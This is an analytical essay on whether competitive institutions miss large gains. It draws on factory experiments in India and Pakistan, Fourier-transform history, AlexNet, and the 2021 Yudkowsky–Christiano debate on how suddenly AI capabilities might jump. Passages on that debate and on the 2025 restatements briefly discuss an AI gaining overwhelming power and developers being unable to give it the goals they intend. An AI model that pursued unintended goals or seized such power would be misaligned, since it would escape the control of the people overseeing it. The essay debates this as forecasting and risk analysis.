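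Many of the plants had dirty floors and disorganised stores of yarn and spare parts, according to *Increasing Firm Productivity through Management Consulting Services in India*, a study summary from J-PAL, a research network that runs such trials. Oil stains, broken threads and wrong colours were so common that 19% of the workforce did nothing but check and mend cloth. The firms held about four months' supply of yarn, and some had lost track of part of it.

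The researchers randomly chose 11 of the 17 firms to receive free help from an international consulting company. The consultants spent a month diagnosing problems in all 17 firms. They then spent four more months in the 11 chosen firms introducing practices from a list of 38, all of them standard in American, European and Japanese factories. The other six firms got little beyond the diagnosis. The practices were simple, such as regular maintenance, tidy floors and bonuses for good work. Staff also began to record every fault in the cloth, and managers reviewed the records daily. This let them deal with a faulty loom the next day. Before, it might have spoiled cloth for weeks.

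Productivity rose by 17% in the first year, and faults fell by about half. J-PAL estimates that each treated plant gained about $325,000 a year in profit. Owners had hinted that a whole firm made between $500,000 and $1 million a year, so the gain they had missed was very large.

These figures are less exact than they look. Bloom, Eifert and colleagues (2011) explain in the working-paper version of *Does Management Matter?* that the owners would not show anyone their accounts, so the researchers had to estimate profits from changes in mending work, stocks and output. Their estimates in that version were also lower, at 11% for productivity and about $230,000 for profit. The evidence that the practices helped is much stronger. Quality and output improved in every treated plant, while the comparison plants, where consultants were also taking measurements, showed no such pattern. Owners also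 copied the new practices in their other plants, which suggests they found them useful.

A firm that had to pay for the advice would have spent about $250,000. In the comments under Blattman's *Evidence of $100 bills lying on (Indian) sidewalks*, someone who seems to be one of the researchers wrote that such a firm would roughly break even in the first year and make money only from the second. The size of the gain therefore depends on how long the practices last. *Do Management Interventions Last?* (Bloom, Mahajan and colleagues, 2020) reports that nine years after the experiment, the treated plants had dropped about half of the practices they had adopted, often because a manager had left or the directors were short of time, but were still well ahead of the comparison plants. If the extra profit halved after the first year and an owner discounted future money at 20% a year, five years of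 extra profit would still have been worth about $620,000 at the start, more than twice the consultants' fee.

The owners held most of the shares, so they would have kept the extra profit, and they needed nobody's approval to change how they ran their looms. The researchers think the main obstacle was ignorance, though J-PAL calls the evidence for this speculative. Owners who did not record faults generally knew that other firms did, but they did not believe it would be profitable. Many said their quality matched that of other local firms. They had often never heard of less common practices, such as daily factory meetings. Some owners also had little interest in finding out. The consultants had offered free help to 66 firms, and 49 did not take part. Those that gave a reason mostly said they did not need help or their senior managers could not spare a day a week.

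Conditions in India explain much of why imitation, entry and takeover had all failed to correct these firms. *Does Management Matter?* (Bloom, 2011), a policy brief on the experiment, notes that Chinese imports faced tariffs of 50% and that the government restricted foreign ownership. Well-run Indian firms could not easily grow and push out the others, because owners were afraid to give much power to managers from outside the family, who might steal from them, and the courts were too overloaded to be relied on. A hostile takeover was practically impossible, since families controlled all 17 firms, including the only one listed on the stock exchange.

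The lack of imitation is harder to explain this way, because a tariff doesn't stop a mill owner from copying his neighbour. Yet when Bloom and colleagues returned after nine years, few of the practices had spread from one firm in the study to another. Large differences in productivity also survive in richer and more open economies. The 2011 working paper cites research on American plants that make simple products such as cement, white bread and oak flooring, where plants near the top of the productivity range were about twice as productive as those near the bottom. Cement and bread are expensive to ship, which gives a weak plant some local protection, but much less than the Indian mills had.

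### A better way to cut pentagons

The football makers of Sialkot, in Pakistan, are more exposed to competition. They sell nearly all their output abroad, and their customers include the largest global brands. For *Organizational Barriers to Technology Adoption* (2017), Atkin, Chaudhry and colleagues gave some of these firms a cheaper way to cut their material to see whether they would use it.

A standard football has 20 hexagons and 12 pentagons. Workers cut them from sheets of artificial leather with a metal die, which works like a pastry cutter. Pentagons, unlike hexagons, can't fit together without gaps, so even experienced cutters wasted 20% to 24% of a sheet when cutting them. The researchers first offered a consultant $4,125 to find an improvement, but he found none. Then one of them happened to watch a YouTube video of a Chinese factory that arranged the pentagons differently. He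 and an architect designed a die for the new pattern, and learned only afterwards that mathematicians had published it in 1990 and it was on Wikipedia. With the new die, a cutter could get at least 272 pentagons of the usual size from a sheet, compared with about 250 before.

A typical firm would save about 0.8% of its costs, or $413 a month, after paying its cutters for the extra time. This was a worthwhile saving in an industry with profit margins of about 8%. The die and the other changes cost at most about $208 per cutter, and the median firm could recover this in 43 days.

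In May 2012 the researchers gave the die to 35 firms. Fifteen months later, only five had used it to make more than 1,000 balls. The most common reason the others gave was that employees had resisted. More than 90% of firms paid their cutters by the piece, and the new die slowed the cutters down, at least while they were learning. Cutters would lose wages while the owner got the savings, so some misled their employers about how useful the die was. One of the largest firms in the city, which paid its cutters a monthly salary and a bonus, had not received a free die and bought 40 of them.

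The researchers then tested this explanation. In September 2013 they randomly divided the 31 firms that had received the die and were still in business into two groups, each with 13 firms that had not yet adopted it. At each firm in the first group, they offered a single bonus of $150 to one cutter and $120 to one printer if he showed the owner he could work with the new die. The second group got a reminder and the offer of another demonstration. Within six months, five of the 13 firms in the first group had adopted the die, compared with none of the 13 in the second.

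The numbers are small, and most of the firms that were offered the bonus still did not adopt. But the median firm sold about $57,000 worth of footballs a month, so any owner could have afforded $270. Atkin and colleagues cannot tell whether the owners had never thought of changing how they paid people or had decided that it was too much trouble. Either way, this case fits Yudkowsky's theory better than the Indian case does, because the people who knew whether the die worked stood to lose by telling the owners, who could not easily find out for themselves.

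Competition had not removed the waste, perhaps because a cost difference of about 1% is too small to drive any firm out of business. Large firms in rich countries can be slow to adopt better methods too. Atkin and colleagues cite a 1961 study of American iron and steel makers that found half of the major firms took more than ten years to adopt technologies that all of them eventually used.

Established firms can therefore miss a large gain for years when they have little competition, and firms with plenty of competition can miss a small one. Yudkowsky's argument about AI depends on a stronger claim, that well-funded competitors can all miss a large gain. The two cases also differ because the Indian owners were adopting methods that factories elsewhere already used, while AI companies have to guess which untested methods will work.

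### Neglected gains and unreachable ones

People may miss a gain because those who could find it have no reason to look, or because it is too hard for them to find. The pentagon die was a neglected gain. Once people with a reason to care had spent some time on the problem, a video and a drawing were enough. In work on the Fourier transform, by contrast, capable people search hard and find little.

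The Fourier transform breaks a signal, such as a second of recorded sound, into the frequencies that make it up. Phones and medical scanners use it constantly. Calculating it directly for n measurements takes about n² steps. In 1965 James Cooley and John Tukey published a faster method, the fast Fourier transform, which takes about n log₂ n steps. For a million measurements, that is about 20 million steps instead of a trillion. Mathematicians long thought that no method could do fundamentally better.

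Specialists still kept looking for improvements. In 1973 Jacques Morgenstern proved that n log n was the best possible growth rate for methods that multiply only by small constants, but this left open whether larger constants could help. In 2007 Steven Johnson and Matteo Frigo published a version of the fast Fourier transform that used about 6% fewer arithmetic operations than a record that had stood since 1968. People willing to work that hard for 6% also had a reason to look for a better growth rate, since finding one would have made them famous. The belief that the old method was optimal may have discouraged some of them, just as the senior professor discourages his colleague. But after so much effort the field had probably exhausted its neglected gains, and any large one that remained was likely too hard for the searchers to find.

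More money and people should use up a field's neglected gains, as Christiano expects, but they do much less to deplete gains that nobody can reach yet. When a new tool makes such gains possible, whoever has the tool may find several in quick succession. A jump of this kind in a crowded part of AI would count against Christiano's forecast, but it wouldn't support Yudkowsky's low opinion of institutions. A breakthrough would support that opinion only if a competent team could have made it earlier, at modest cost and with the tools and knowledge it already had.

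## The 2021 debate between Yudkowsky and Christiano

Yudkowsky and Christiano argued on Discord, a chat service, on several days between September and November 2021. Yudkowsky began by posting his reactions to "Takeoff speeds" as he read it, and Christiano joined in that evening. Others who worked on AI safety joined at times, including Ajeya Cotra and Rohin Shah, a researcher at the AI laboratory DeepMind. Each man found the other's view hard to restate, so they went over the main points several times. Christiano gave the clearest statement of his view near the end.

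### Two claims about crowded fields

By then they were discussing EfficientZero, a new program that learned Atari video games from very little play, which Yudkowsky had offered as a possible counterexample. In the November transcript, Christiano replied with two claims. The first was that a giant jump would surprise him on a problem where many people are making slow, steady progress, and that he doesn't expect such jumps to make up most of the progress. The second was that if solving a problem is worth a lot of money, many people will generally be trying to solve it. His forecast needs both claims, because steady progress in crowded fields would be irrelevant if powerful AI came from a field where almost no one was working.

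Christiano meant both as claims about what typically happens, so a single jump doesn't refute him. He said that how much a fourfold improvement in one year should surprise him depends on how fast the field was already moving, how many people had worked on the earlier systems, and whether those people were trying to improve that measure. The probability of such a jump falls as the field gets busier but never reaches zero. To predict better than Christiano, Yudkowsky would have to give higher odds to the jumps that happen without also giving high odds to many that don't.

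Christiano also expects individual projects to make sudden gains. Yudkowsky described an AI system that starts working only when somebody tells its builders about batch normalization, a technique that keeps the signals inside a network at a manageable size during training. In their first published conversation, Christiano agreed that this sort of thing would happen all the time, but not to the best system in the world. The leading teams have already taken the easy gains, so they rarely find a giant one.

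A week later, Christiano, Cotra and Yudkowsky discussed how predictable AI progress had become. Christiano said that individual design changes were having smaller effects and that the law of large numbers applied. If a year's progress is the sum of a hundred independent improvements, each worth one point give or take a point, the total will be about a hundred points give or take ten. But the averaging fails if one improvement can be worth as much as all the others together. A reader of the November transcript suggested that smoothness depends on both how lumpy the available discoveries are and how much effort goes into finding them. If the discoveries are lumpy enough, even spending trillions of dollars may not make progress smooth.

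Another reader doubted that crowds make progress smooth. Many people will join a field that offers many small improvements, because the work pays and doesn't require exceptional talent, but hardly anyone will join a field that offers only a few large ones. In that case the steady progress causes the crowd, so a crowd in AI today is good evidence about the discoveries people are making now but weak evidence about later ones. Christiano's examples of busy, steadily improving industries fit this explanation as well as they fit his.

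### A world without secrets

The day after the first conversation, Yudkowsky used an idea from Peter Thiel to describe what he took to be the assumption behind Christiano's essay. Thiel thinks innovation in physical technology has slowed partly because people no longer believe in secrets. They divide the world into things everybody already knows and mysteries nobody will ever solve, so they see no reason to look for anything. Yudkowsky objected that Christiano's forecast requires these people to be right in the future, at least about AI, because anyone who knew a secret about the key path could get far ahead on it.

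One reader thought that this exaggerated what Christiano's forecast requires. The forecast rules out a single secret that would take the world from fast economic growth to overwhelming technological power in one step, but it allows for many billion-dollar secrets that different companies could discover at different times. Yudkowsky had described the alternative to his own view as a great many small innovations, each receiving $10 million from investors. Most of what separates the two men lies between one enormous secret and many small innovations, and a low opinion of investors doesn't settle how big the biggest secret is.

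Yudkowsky did not insist that there must be such a secret. He could imagine powerful AI coming from further work on an approach that had already made its first investors rich and that dozens of companies were now racing to develop. He could even imagine it arriving in the middle of the investment boom, though this sounded less like the history of technology he knew, and he allowed that historians may prefer the more interesting cases. But he rejected Christiano's treatment of this as the default. He said that some industries do work that way but are a narrow precedent, and that even in chipmaking the Taiwanese company TSMC had a lead over its rivals, as Intel had before it.

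Yudkowsky made a similar argument about finance. In September 2021, share prices were falling on news about Evergrande, a troubled Chinese property developer he had been reading about for several weeks. In Christiano and colleagues' transcript, he asks why anyone should expect investors in AI to act early and smoothly when investors in shares, who are far more numerous and face fewer barriers, had reacted late and all at once. Christiano noted that the market had drifted down 2.5% over two weeks and then fallen 1.5% between Friday and Tuesday, and told readers to draw whatever lesson they liked. Yudkowsky answered that he had meant the larger swings closer to Evergrande itself.

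The example is weak evidence of inefficiency. Even an efficient price can move sharply, so a sudden fall counts as a failure only if someone could have predicted it, and someone who has read about a company's troubles may still not know when its shares will drop. But the example does count against the view that clever investors prevent sudden changes. If every AI company learned of a powerful new method on the same morning, progress could jump without any company having overlooked anything, and no company would be ahead of the others. Inadequacy would instead explain how one company could find such a method while the rest were pursuing different ones.

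### Aeroplanes, bombs, Bitcoin and vaccines

Yudkowsky claimed that technology has often advanced in places where investment "wasn't dense enough to guarantee overlap", as with the Wright brothers. Christiano replied that their aeroplane became important only after much improvement, by which time aviation was turning into an industry. He also thought that so few people had been working on aeroplanes because the early ones were useless.

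Christiano believes that an innovation usually starts small, and that by the time it has a large effect, many firms are competing to improve it. He expects AI to develop as early computers, cars, trains, rockets, solar panels and genome sequencing did, and he told Yudkowsky that Yudkowsky's picture of AI resembled only nuclear weapons. The example of the Wright brothers supports Yudkowsky on who makes the first version and Christiano on how much that version matters.

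The atomic bomb is harder for Christiano, because the first ones destroyed cities. He admitted that it was further towards Yudkowsky's end of the range than almost anything else. He had two answers:

- **The cost.** The Manhattan Project, the American programme that built the bomb, took years and tens of billions of dollars. He thought that a few more years and a few more tens of billions would have made nuclear weapons a significantly cheaper way to destroy things, but not absurdly cheaper.
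- **The builder.** He said it was no coincidence that the bomb came from the country that was outspending practically the whole rest of the world on weapons. He then corrected himself. The United States accounted for about 35% of world spending on munitions, and the Manhattan Project for only a couple of per cent of munitions spending.

Yudkowsky suspected that someone determined to find a smooth graph could find one for the bomb too, for instance by averaging its destructive power over everything the industry had spent. The corrected figures partly support both views. The richest competitor won, as Christiano would expect, but a couple of per cent of the munitions budget bought a weapon that no other country had. Yudkowsky thinks the decisive AI project might likewise account for a small share of the industry's spending and produce something no competitor has. Christiano asked for another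 technology with such a sudden impact, and Yudkowsky again cited the Wright brothers.

Yudkowsky used Bitcoin to show that a breakthrough can lack a nearly-as-good predecessor. He also used it to argue that regulation in the modern economy blocks small improvements, so that only innovations powerful enough to get past the rules succeed. A digital currency 10% better than e-gold, an earlier one, would have failed, because e-gold was already illegal. A new currency had to be able to survive without permission. By the same reasoning, slightly weaker AI might be very capable and still earn little, because nobody would let it build houses or sell medicines. Investors would then see little profit to chase, so they would not crowd into the field as Christiano expects.

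This is an ingenious use of the inadequacy thesis, since it blames the neglect on bad rules rather than foolish investors. Christiano answered that Bitcoin was small even compared with the AI of 2021, and that plenty of production is less restricted, including factories, robots, solar panels and semiconductors. Some countries might refuse to build things, but he thought it unlikely that all would. Cotra added that Google was already using machine learning to divide work among its own chips, and that programmers were starting to use Codex, OpenAI's coding assistant. Yudkowsky agreed that coding was relatively unregulated. Christiano's position has held up better, since by late 2026 AI was writing most of the code at the leading AI companies, which needed no regulator's permission to use it.

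The fourth case was the pandemic. Yudkowsky pointed out that scientists could already design a vaccine in a day, and that the rest of the delay was bureaucratic. On his better-run alternative to Earth, betting markets forecast a pandemic and nobody caps vaccine prices, so the factories are ready in advance. But the price caps weaken his comparison, because a company on Earth that built a factory and left it idle until the next pandemic could not count on charging close to what the vaccine would be worth. Earth's arrangements were inadequate but also inexploitable, and investors who stayed out may have judged their own interests correctly. An AI company, by contrast, can sell what it makes. So although the vaccine case is good evidence that governments fail to buy insurance, it is poor evidence that investors overlook profits they could keep.

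Yudkowsky also gave the example of the software business between 1980 and 2000, which is much closer to AI. He said that he got the wrong answer when he applied Christiano's view to it, because small teams kept beating big corporations. Christiano preferred to argue about predictions, but he said in a later comment that start-ups that suddenly achieve some technical goal account for a very small share of technological progress. Both statements could easily be true, because a small company can beat Microsoft at writing a spreadsheet even if its spreadsheet isn't much better than last year's.

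### What the forecast depends on

In November Yudkowsky asked whether Christiano's view required world-changing AI to come from the mainstream of the field. Could it instead come from some "weird corner" where, a few months earlier, other methods had done all the same things more profitably? Christiano said that something like this was "definitely a load-bearing assumption", and explained it by ranking several areas of research from the least crowded to the most:

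1. learning Atari games from very little play
2. language models in 2016
3. computer vision in 2014
4. language models in 2021
5. computer vision in 2021

He expected anything close to transformative AI, meaning AI that would remake the world economy, to be far more crowded than anything on this list. He thought even language modelling in 2021 was not very competitive, because it was between a thousand and ten thousand times smaller than the semiconductor industry.

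The ranking answers one reader's complaint about Christiano's theory. If a small group built powerful AI with some new Technology X, a defender of the theory could always say afterwards that AI was crowded but Technology X was not, so the theory had predicted the jump. Christiano mostly ruled out this defence by naming a field and a year. He was wrong if the work that leads to transformative AI turns out to have had fewer people and less money behind it than language models had in 2021.

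Christiano's view allowed for the winning method not yet being the most profitable way of doing anything. Methods improve at different speeds, and a new one usually starts out worse than the one it will replace. Suppose the established method scores 100 and gains ten points a year, while a new one scores 20 and doubles every year. After two years the established method is ahead by 120 to 80, and after three it is behind by 130 to 160. Christiano thinks that in a small field nobody notices the new method until it has overtaken the old one. In a big field people notice earlier, and by the time the new method overtakes the old one, they are already spending a good fraction as much on it.

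This works only if people can see the new line. Christiano accepted that a private team might put in twenty person-years of work before announcing anything, so that outsiders would see a sudden jump where insiders had seen gradual progress. In 2021 he thought such surprises were quickly becoming rarer. But by 2026 the leading companies had stronger models than they had released, so some of the progress was again hidden from the public.

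Yudkowsky also asked what evidence could count against Christiano's view early enough to matter. Christiano said he would regard his view as seriously challenged if clever insights in uncrowded areas led to big AI applications. For example, he would be very surprised if the EfficientZero paper supplied a crucial ingredient for robots that learn by trial and error, because much larger teams with over $100 million in funding were working on that problem. Such cases would count for more the closer they were to transformative AI. In his September exchange with Cotra and Yudkowsky, he had also said he would take it as evidence for Yudkowsky's view if AI remained a small industry, or if a new design broke the steady relationship between model size and performance.

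Yudkowsky found it harder to say what would count against his view, since it allows for many futures. He granted that an outsider should start to lean towards Christiano if spending on a single project to build powerful AI passed $50 billion. But the two men's tests don't test quite the same thing, because a vast industry would confirm Christiano's claim that money follows value, while Yudkowsky could still expect the decisive method to come from a cheap project at its edge.

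### Neglect cuts both ways

Yudkowsky and Christiano discussed machine translation as a concrete example. Yudkowsky thought that GPT-3, a program OpenAI released in 2020 to predict and write text, must understand language well enough to translate it superbly, if somebody could work out how to use that understanding. He guessed that perhaps 300 programmers worldwide were working on translation. He thought most were applying known methods to another language or making some tiny change that beat the previous record by 1.2% and earned them a publication. He said people could go on missing the better approach for an arbitrarily long time.

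Christiano asked why the same thing wouldn't happen to transformative AI. He argued that if researchers can overlook a good idea in translation for years, they can do the same in powerful AI, which would then improve at the dull, steady pace of Google's published research. He asked why Yudkowsky would put the chance of an upset from nowhere at something like 50% for powerful AI but below 10% for translation. Yudkowsky replied that he wasn't sure this was where they disagreed, and suggested talking about the past instead.

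A small calculation helps answer this question. Suppose a laboratory has begun work on a promising method and needs a year to finish, and each rival has a 10% chance of starting on the same method during that year. If the rivals decide independently, the chance that none of them starts on it is 0.9^n, where n is the number of rivals. This chance soon becomes very small as n grows.

Now suppose the rivals read the same papers and trust the same experts. There is a 30% chance that they all think the method is a dead end and none of them tries it. Otherwise each has about a 14% chance of trying it, so each rival's overall chance is still 10%.

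| Number of rivals | Chance of a lone lead if rivals decide independently | Chance of a lone lead if rivals share a belief |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 59% | 62% |
| 10 | 35% | 45% |
| 20 | 12% | 33% |
| 50 | 0.5% | 30% |

Christiano's crowd of rivals prevents a lone lead, as he intends, if the rivals judge independently. If they share a belief, however, the chance of a lone lead never falls below 30%, no matter how many join, so a hundred laboratories that all defer to the same opinion offer little more protection than one.

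Real laboratories are less uniform than that. When Christiano suggested that DeepMind might not find fast learning on Atari games interesting, Shah replied that the company was big and diverse enough for at least some of the relevant people to disagree. If each of 50 rivals has even a 1% chance of trying the method when the field as a whole thinks it hopeless, the chance of a lone lead drops from 30% to about 18%.

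The calculation so far assumes that one laboratory has already started. Christiano objects that this laboratory belongs to the same field and has probably absorbed the same belief that the method is hopeless. If 50 teams all believe this, and each has a 1% chance of trying the method in a given year, the most likely result that year is that nobody tries it (61%). There is a 31% chance that exactly one team does and a 9% chance that two or more do. But if the odds stay the same, some team will eventually try, and there is about a three-in-four chance that it will be alone when it does.

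Neglect therefore delays a discovery, and a single team then tends to make it. The delay can also make the discovery more powerful, because computing gets cheaper in the meantime and the team can use more of it from the start. This is the best argument for a connection between inadequacy and jumps.

A discovery made by only one team does not necessarily produce a jump in AI capabilities. A 5% improvement in performance would give the team little advantage, and a tenfold improvement would give it only a three-month lead if the other 49 teams could copy the method in that time. The inadequacy thesis does not determine how large the gain will be. It might suggest that rivals will be slow to copy the method, but a working demonstration is just the kind of evidence that persuades researchers. Yudkowsky relied on a different premise for the size and speed of the gain.

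### A core that works all at once

Yudkowsky believes that general intelligence has a core, and that a system with only some of the necessary parts does little until enough of them are in place to work together. At the end of the November transcript, he contrasts two machines. In one, somebody turns a dial up by 50% and things happen 50% faster. In the other, somebody adds a missing gear and the machine begins to move, perhaps slowly at first. He expects AI to resemble the second.

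Yudkowsky's evidence is human evolution. Natural selection favoured human ancestors who were good at chipping handaxes and outwitting one another, and the resulting brains could also design nuclear power stations, which no ancestor had needed to do. Chimpanzees share nearly all of our biology but have only a tiny fraction of our effect on the world. Since evolution can add only a modest number of genes in the time available, he concludes that some fairly small change to a chimpanzee-like brain produces a very wide range of abilities together.

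Christiano argued that chimpanzees are bad at science because they were never selected for it. In his view, qualities that people deliberately improve tend to improve steadily, while others may change abruptly as a side effect. AI developers are trying to make their systems useful, so they will build partly useful ones along the way. Yudkowsky answered that the reason for the leap from chimpanzees to humans doesn't matter much. If a small evolutionary change could have enormous effects, such changes exist, and AI researchers might find one too.

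To show how investors could miss it, he imagined a company that owns the cheetahs. Its manager is as shrewd as any on Earth, copies successful competitors and funds whatever makes animals run faster. For millions of years this manager would have paid for better muscles and tendons and ignored the early humans, who were slow. People eventually travelled faster than cheetahs, but only once they were intelligent enough to build machines, and by then they were close to dominating the planet. Similarly, investors might put their money into AI products such as better factory robots, while the line of research that leads to general intelligence earns almost nothing until very late.

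The manager in this story is competent and free to invest where he likes. He ignores the humans because they are a bad investment by every measure he can see. So if Yudkowsky is right about the core, a jump could happen even if institutions work well. One reader made a related point about the Large Hadron Collider, the particle accelerator near Geneva. If physics allowed the machine to destroy the Earth, nobody could disprove this by showing that it cost only a small share of world output. Economic history is a poor guide to what a particular technology can do. Christiano replied that he was predicting steady progress in AI's performance, not claiming that AI is safe.

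Christiano also thought the cheetah story left out the most valuable customers for AI, which are AI companies. For him, the important date is when AI can replace the people who design robots, rather than when it makes a good robot itself. Evolution has no equivalent, because no animal ever contributed to the design work done by natural selection. An AI that is mediocre at research would already be worth a fortune, especially to AI companies, and he expects such systems to exist for years before any overwhelmingly powerful ones do. Yudkowsky thinks that if AI can replace the designers, the world is about to end or has already ended. He said the equivalent gap in the human case was about an hour, though that was not his best guess for AI.

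Yudkowsky and Christiano came closest to a test when they discussed GPT-3. Christiano did not think it lacked any core. He admitted that it often seemed not to understand what was going on, but expected this to fade as developers enlarged the networks and adjusted their training. Yudkowsky also expected it to fade, but only after a major innovation in design. Yudkowsky then rated several possible changes as large or small. Christiano pointed out that, by these ratings, AI researchers were already making large changes more than once a year, most of them with modest results.

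Christiano suggested looking at how much each innovation improves AI performance. Counting innovations would not settle the debate. If new designs mostly keep AI on its existing trend, or improve it no more than a moderately larger computing budget would have, then he is right. A design that puts a system far above the trend would favour Yudkowsky. This is a better test than asking whether a breakthrough was clever or whether experts saw it coming, because people can measure the size of an improvement.

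Christiano also described what would change his mind. He would have to believe that the research leading to general intelligence is separate from the profitable kind, and either that it is already very close to explosive self-improvement or that the field around it will stay inefficient even when it gets close. He found all of this implausible, but it shows how inadequacy contributes to Yudkowsky's argument. Inadequacy isn't enough to produce a jump by itself, and Yudkowsky might not need it if a separate line of research is already close to success. It matters most if the decisive research is separate but still needs several years of work, because investors would have to keep ignoring it throughout.

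### Restatements in 2025

Steven Byrnes, who studies how brain-like AI might work, revived the idea of a core in *Foom & Doom* (2025) ("foom" is slang for an AI's sudden rise to overwhelming power). Language models had attracted enormous investment by then, but he did not expect them to lead to the most powerful AI. He thought a small team might build it with a more brain-like method and fairly little computing power. He expected the method to need very little further research once it did anything impressive, so a large industry would have no time to form around it. This is Yudkowsky's "weird corner" scenario, except that the mainstream is now much bigger than it was in 2021.

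Mechanize, a start-up that aims to automate human work, defended nearly the opposite view in *The Future of AI Is Already Written* (2025). It argued that technologies appear once the things they depend on exist, regardless of who invents them, and pointed to the many discoveries that several people made independently. If that is the normal pattern, a single developer should rarely have a lead, and any lead should be short. But simultaneous discovery is no evidence that each discovery is small, since two laboratories could make the same huge jump in the same month.

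In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, his colleague at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argued that developers do not know how to give a very powerful AI the goals they intend, so the result would be the same whichever company built it. Their argument did not require a single company to be in the lead. Yudkowsky had already taken this position in 2021, when he told Christiano that he would still expect everyone to die even if AI reached its full power through many small innovations, with competitors investing in all of them and everybody correctly seeing where they led.

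## AlexNet in 2012: a neglected method wins

In 2009 the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li released ImageNet, a collection of about 14 million photographs that people had sorted into nearly 22,000 categories. The next year she turned part of it into an annual contest. Each team trained a program on about 1.2 million pictures in 1,000 categories, then ran it on pictures it had not seen. The program could make five guesses per picture, and the judges counted an error only if all five were wrong.

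Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and their supervisor Geoffrey Hinton at the University of Toronto won the 2012 contest with an error rate of 16.4%, compared with 26.2% for the runner-up. They trained their neural network, now called AlexNet, on two gaming graphics cards.

AlexNet was a convolutional network, which learns small pattern detectors and slides each one across the whole picture. A detector that has learned to find an edge in one corner can therefore find one anywhere, and the network has far fewer numbers to learn than if it treated every part of the picture separately. The first layer picks out edges and patches of colour, and later layers combine these into more complicated shapes. AlexNet had eight layers and 60 million adjustable numbers. Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton report in *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (2012, republished 2017) that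 training took five or six days and went through the 1.2 million pictures about 90 times.

They also used a few simple tricks. They chose artificial neurons that output zero whenever their input is negative, because networks built from them learn several times faster. To stop the network from memorising the pictures, they showed it shifted and mirrored copies. They also switched off a random half of the neurons in two layers at each training step, a technique called dropout.

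*ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (2014), the organisers' account of the contest, gives the results up to 2014. The 2015 figure comes from *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2015), which describes that year's winner.

| Year | Winner's error | Runner-up's error | Teams |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | 28.2% | 33.6% | 11 |
| 2011 | 25.8% | 31.0% | 4 |
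| 2012 (AlexNet) | 16.4% | 26.2% | 6 |
| 2013 | 11.7% | 13.0% | 24 |
| 2014 | 6.7% | 7.3% | 36 |
| 2015 | 3.6% | – | – |

A trained person gets about 5% wrong, according to the textbook *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026), so the best programs went from five times the human error rate to below it in four years.

The winning error rate fell by 2.4 percentage points between the first two contests and by 9.4 points in 2012. At the earlier rate, the 2012 drop would have taken about four years, so AlexNet was about three years ahead of the trend. AI Impacts' *Effect of AlexNet on historic trends in image recognition* gives the same figure, and gives four or six years on two other scales that account for errors becoming harder to remove as they get rarer. Two contests are very little to base a trend on, and even six years is well short of the ten that AI Impacts was looking for.

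AlexNet cut the winning error rate by 36%, less than the 2014 and 2015 winners, which cut it by 43% and 47%. But its lead was unusually large. The second-placed team made 60% more errors than AlexNet, compared with about 20% more than the winner in the first two contests and about 10% more in 2013 and 2014. As more teams joined, the yearly improvements did not get smaller, but no team got far ahead of the others again.

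### Out of fashion

Convolutional networks were more than twenty years old by 2012. Yann LeCun developed them at Bell Labs around 1990 to read handwritten digits, and at one point his system read more than 10% of the cheques deposited in the United States. Understanding AI's *Why the deep learning boom caught almost everyone by surprise* reports that the networks then did badly on larger and more complex images, and many researchers moved to other methods, such as support vector machines, which had more elegant mathematics. The article's author took a course on AI at Princeton in 2008 and came away thinking neural networks were a backwater. Li's team was creating ImageNet in the same building and gave little thought to neural networks.

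The change of fashion affected what people could publish. In 2000 the organisers of the Neural Information Processing Systems conference announced that papers with "neural networks" in the title were less likely to be accepted. Three Microsoft researchers, Simard, Steinkraus and Platt, recalled the announcement in their 2003 paper *Best Practices for Convolutional Neural Networks Applied to Visual Document Analysis*. They had just set a record for reading handwritten digits with a simple convolutional network. They thought other engineers avoided the method because it was complicated to program and training a network seemed to require "arcane black magic".

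Opinion in computer vision was harsher. Around the time of AlexNet's win, the field's leading conference rejected a paper by LeCun and his colleagues. According to Krizhevsky and colleagues, the conference rejected it on the grounds that a system based on neural networks couldn't teach anyone how to design a vision system. Most vision researchers believed they had to design such systems by hand, using a detailed understanding of the task.

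Few groups kept working on convolutional networks. In slides for a talk, LeCun (2009) cited his own work, Garcia's and Yu's as examples of the approach. He didn't mean the list to be complete, but it is short for a method then two decades old. The next year, LeCun (2010) listed the usual objections to training deep networks. One was that for large networks "it will be horrible!", though he added in brackets that it wouldn't really.

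Funding was also modest. LeCun, Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, another early advocate, later gave much of the credit for the revival to the Canadian Institute for Advanced Research, which had brought a group of researchers together. In *Critique of Paper by "Deep Learning Conspiracy" (Nature 521 p 436)*, Jürgen Schmidhuber, who worked on neural networks in Switzerland, calls this account misleading because it leaves out earlier work funded by other sources. His own group got part of its funding from a Swiss government programme, for a project on filling in forms.

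The neglect was narrower than people usually suggest. Cardon, Cointet and Mazières (2018), in *Neurons Spike Back*, counted citations and found that work on neural networks had overtaken work on rule-based AI by the mid-1990s. Many people were using neural networks, but very few were training big ones to recognise objects in photographs, and the specialists in that problem didn't take the approach seriously.

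An inadequacy theorist can draw a good deal of support from this history. Without anyone forbidding it, researchers avoided a promising method because reviewers disliked it, and reviewers disliked it partly because so few good researchers used it. One vision researcher who saw Krizhevsky present the result in October 2012 told Cardon and colleagues that it had made about ten years of the field's fine-tuning more or less obsolete. In the same account, Li asks LeCun whether the new models are fundamentally different from his models of the 1980s, and he replies that they are exactly the same.

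Large companies had not done much better than the universities. Patrice Simard, who led the 2003 Microsoft paper, also helped write a 2006 paper on running convolutional networks on graphics cards. So six years before AlexNet, Microsoft employed people who knew both parts of the Toronto team's method, but they were using it to read documents.

### The case for good timing

LeCun was exaggerating when he called the models the same. The design had changed little, but his 1998 network had 60,000 adjustable numbers and AlexNet had a thousand times as many. A network that size needs far more pictures and computing power, and both had become available only recently.

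Before ImageNet, researchers had mostly worked with tens of thousands of labelled images. Li first planned to pay students to sort the pictures, but worked out that this would take more than 18 years. She finished in about two by using Mechanical Turk, an Amazon website for hiring large numbers of people to do tiny tasks. The computing tools were almost as new. Graphics cards do many small calculations at once, which suits neural networks, but they were awkward to use for anything except graphics until Nvidia announced its CUDA programming system in 2006.

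On this reading, the experts were right about neural networks for most of the time they ignored them. One reader of Understanding AI's history argued that the separate parts did not work on their own and only the combination did. People combined the parts within about three years after the last one became available.

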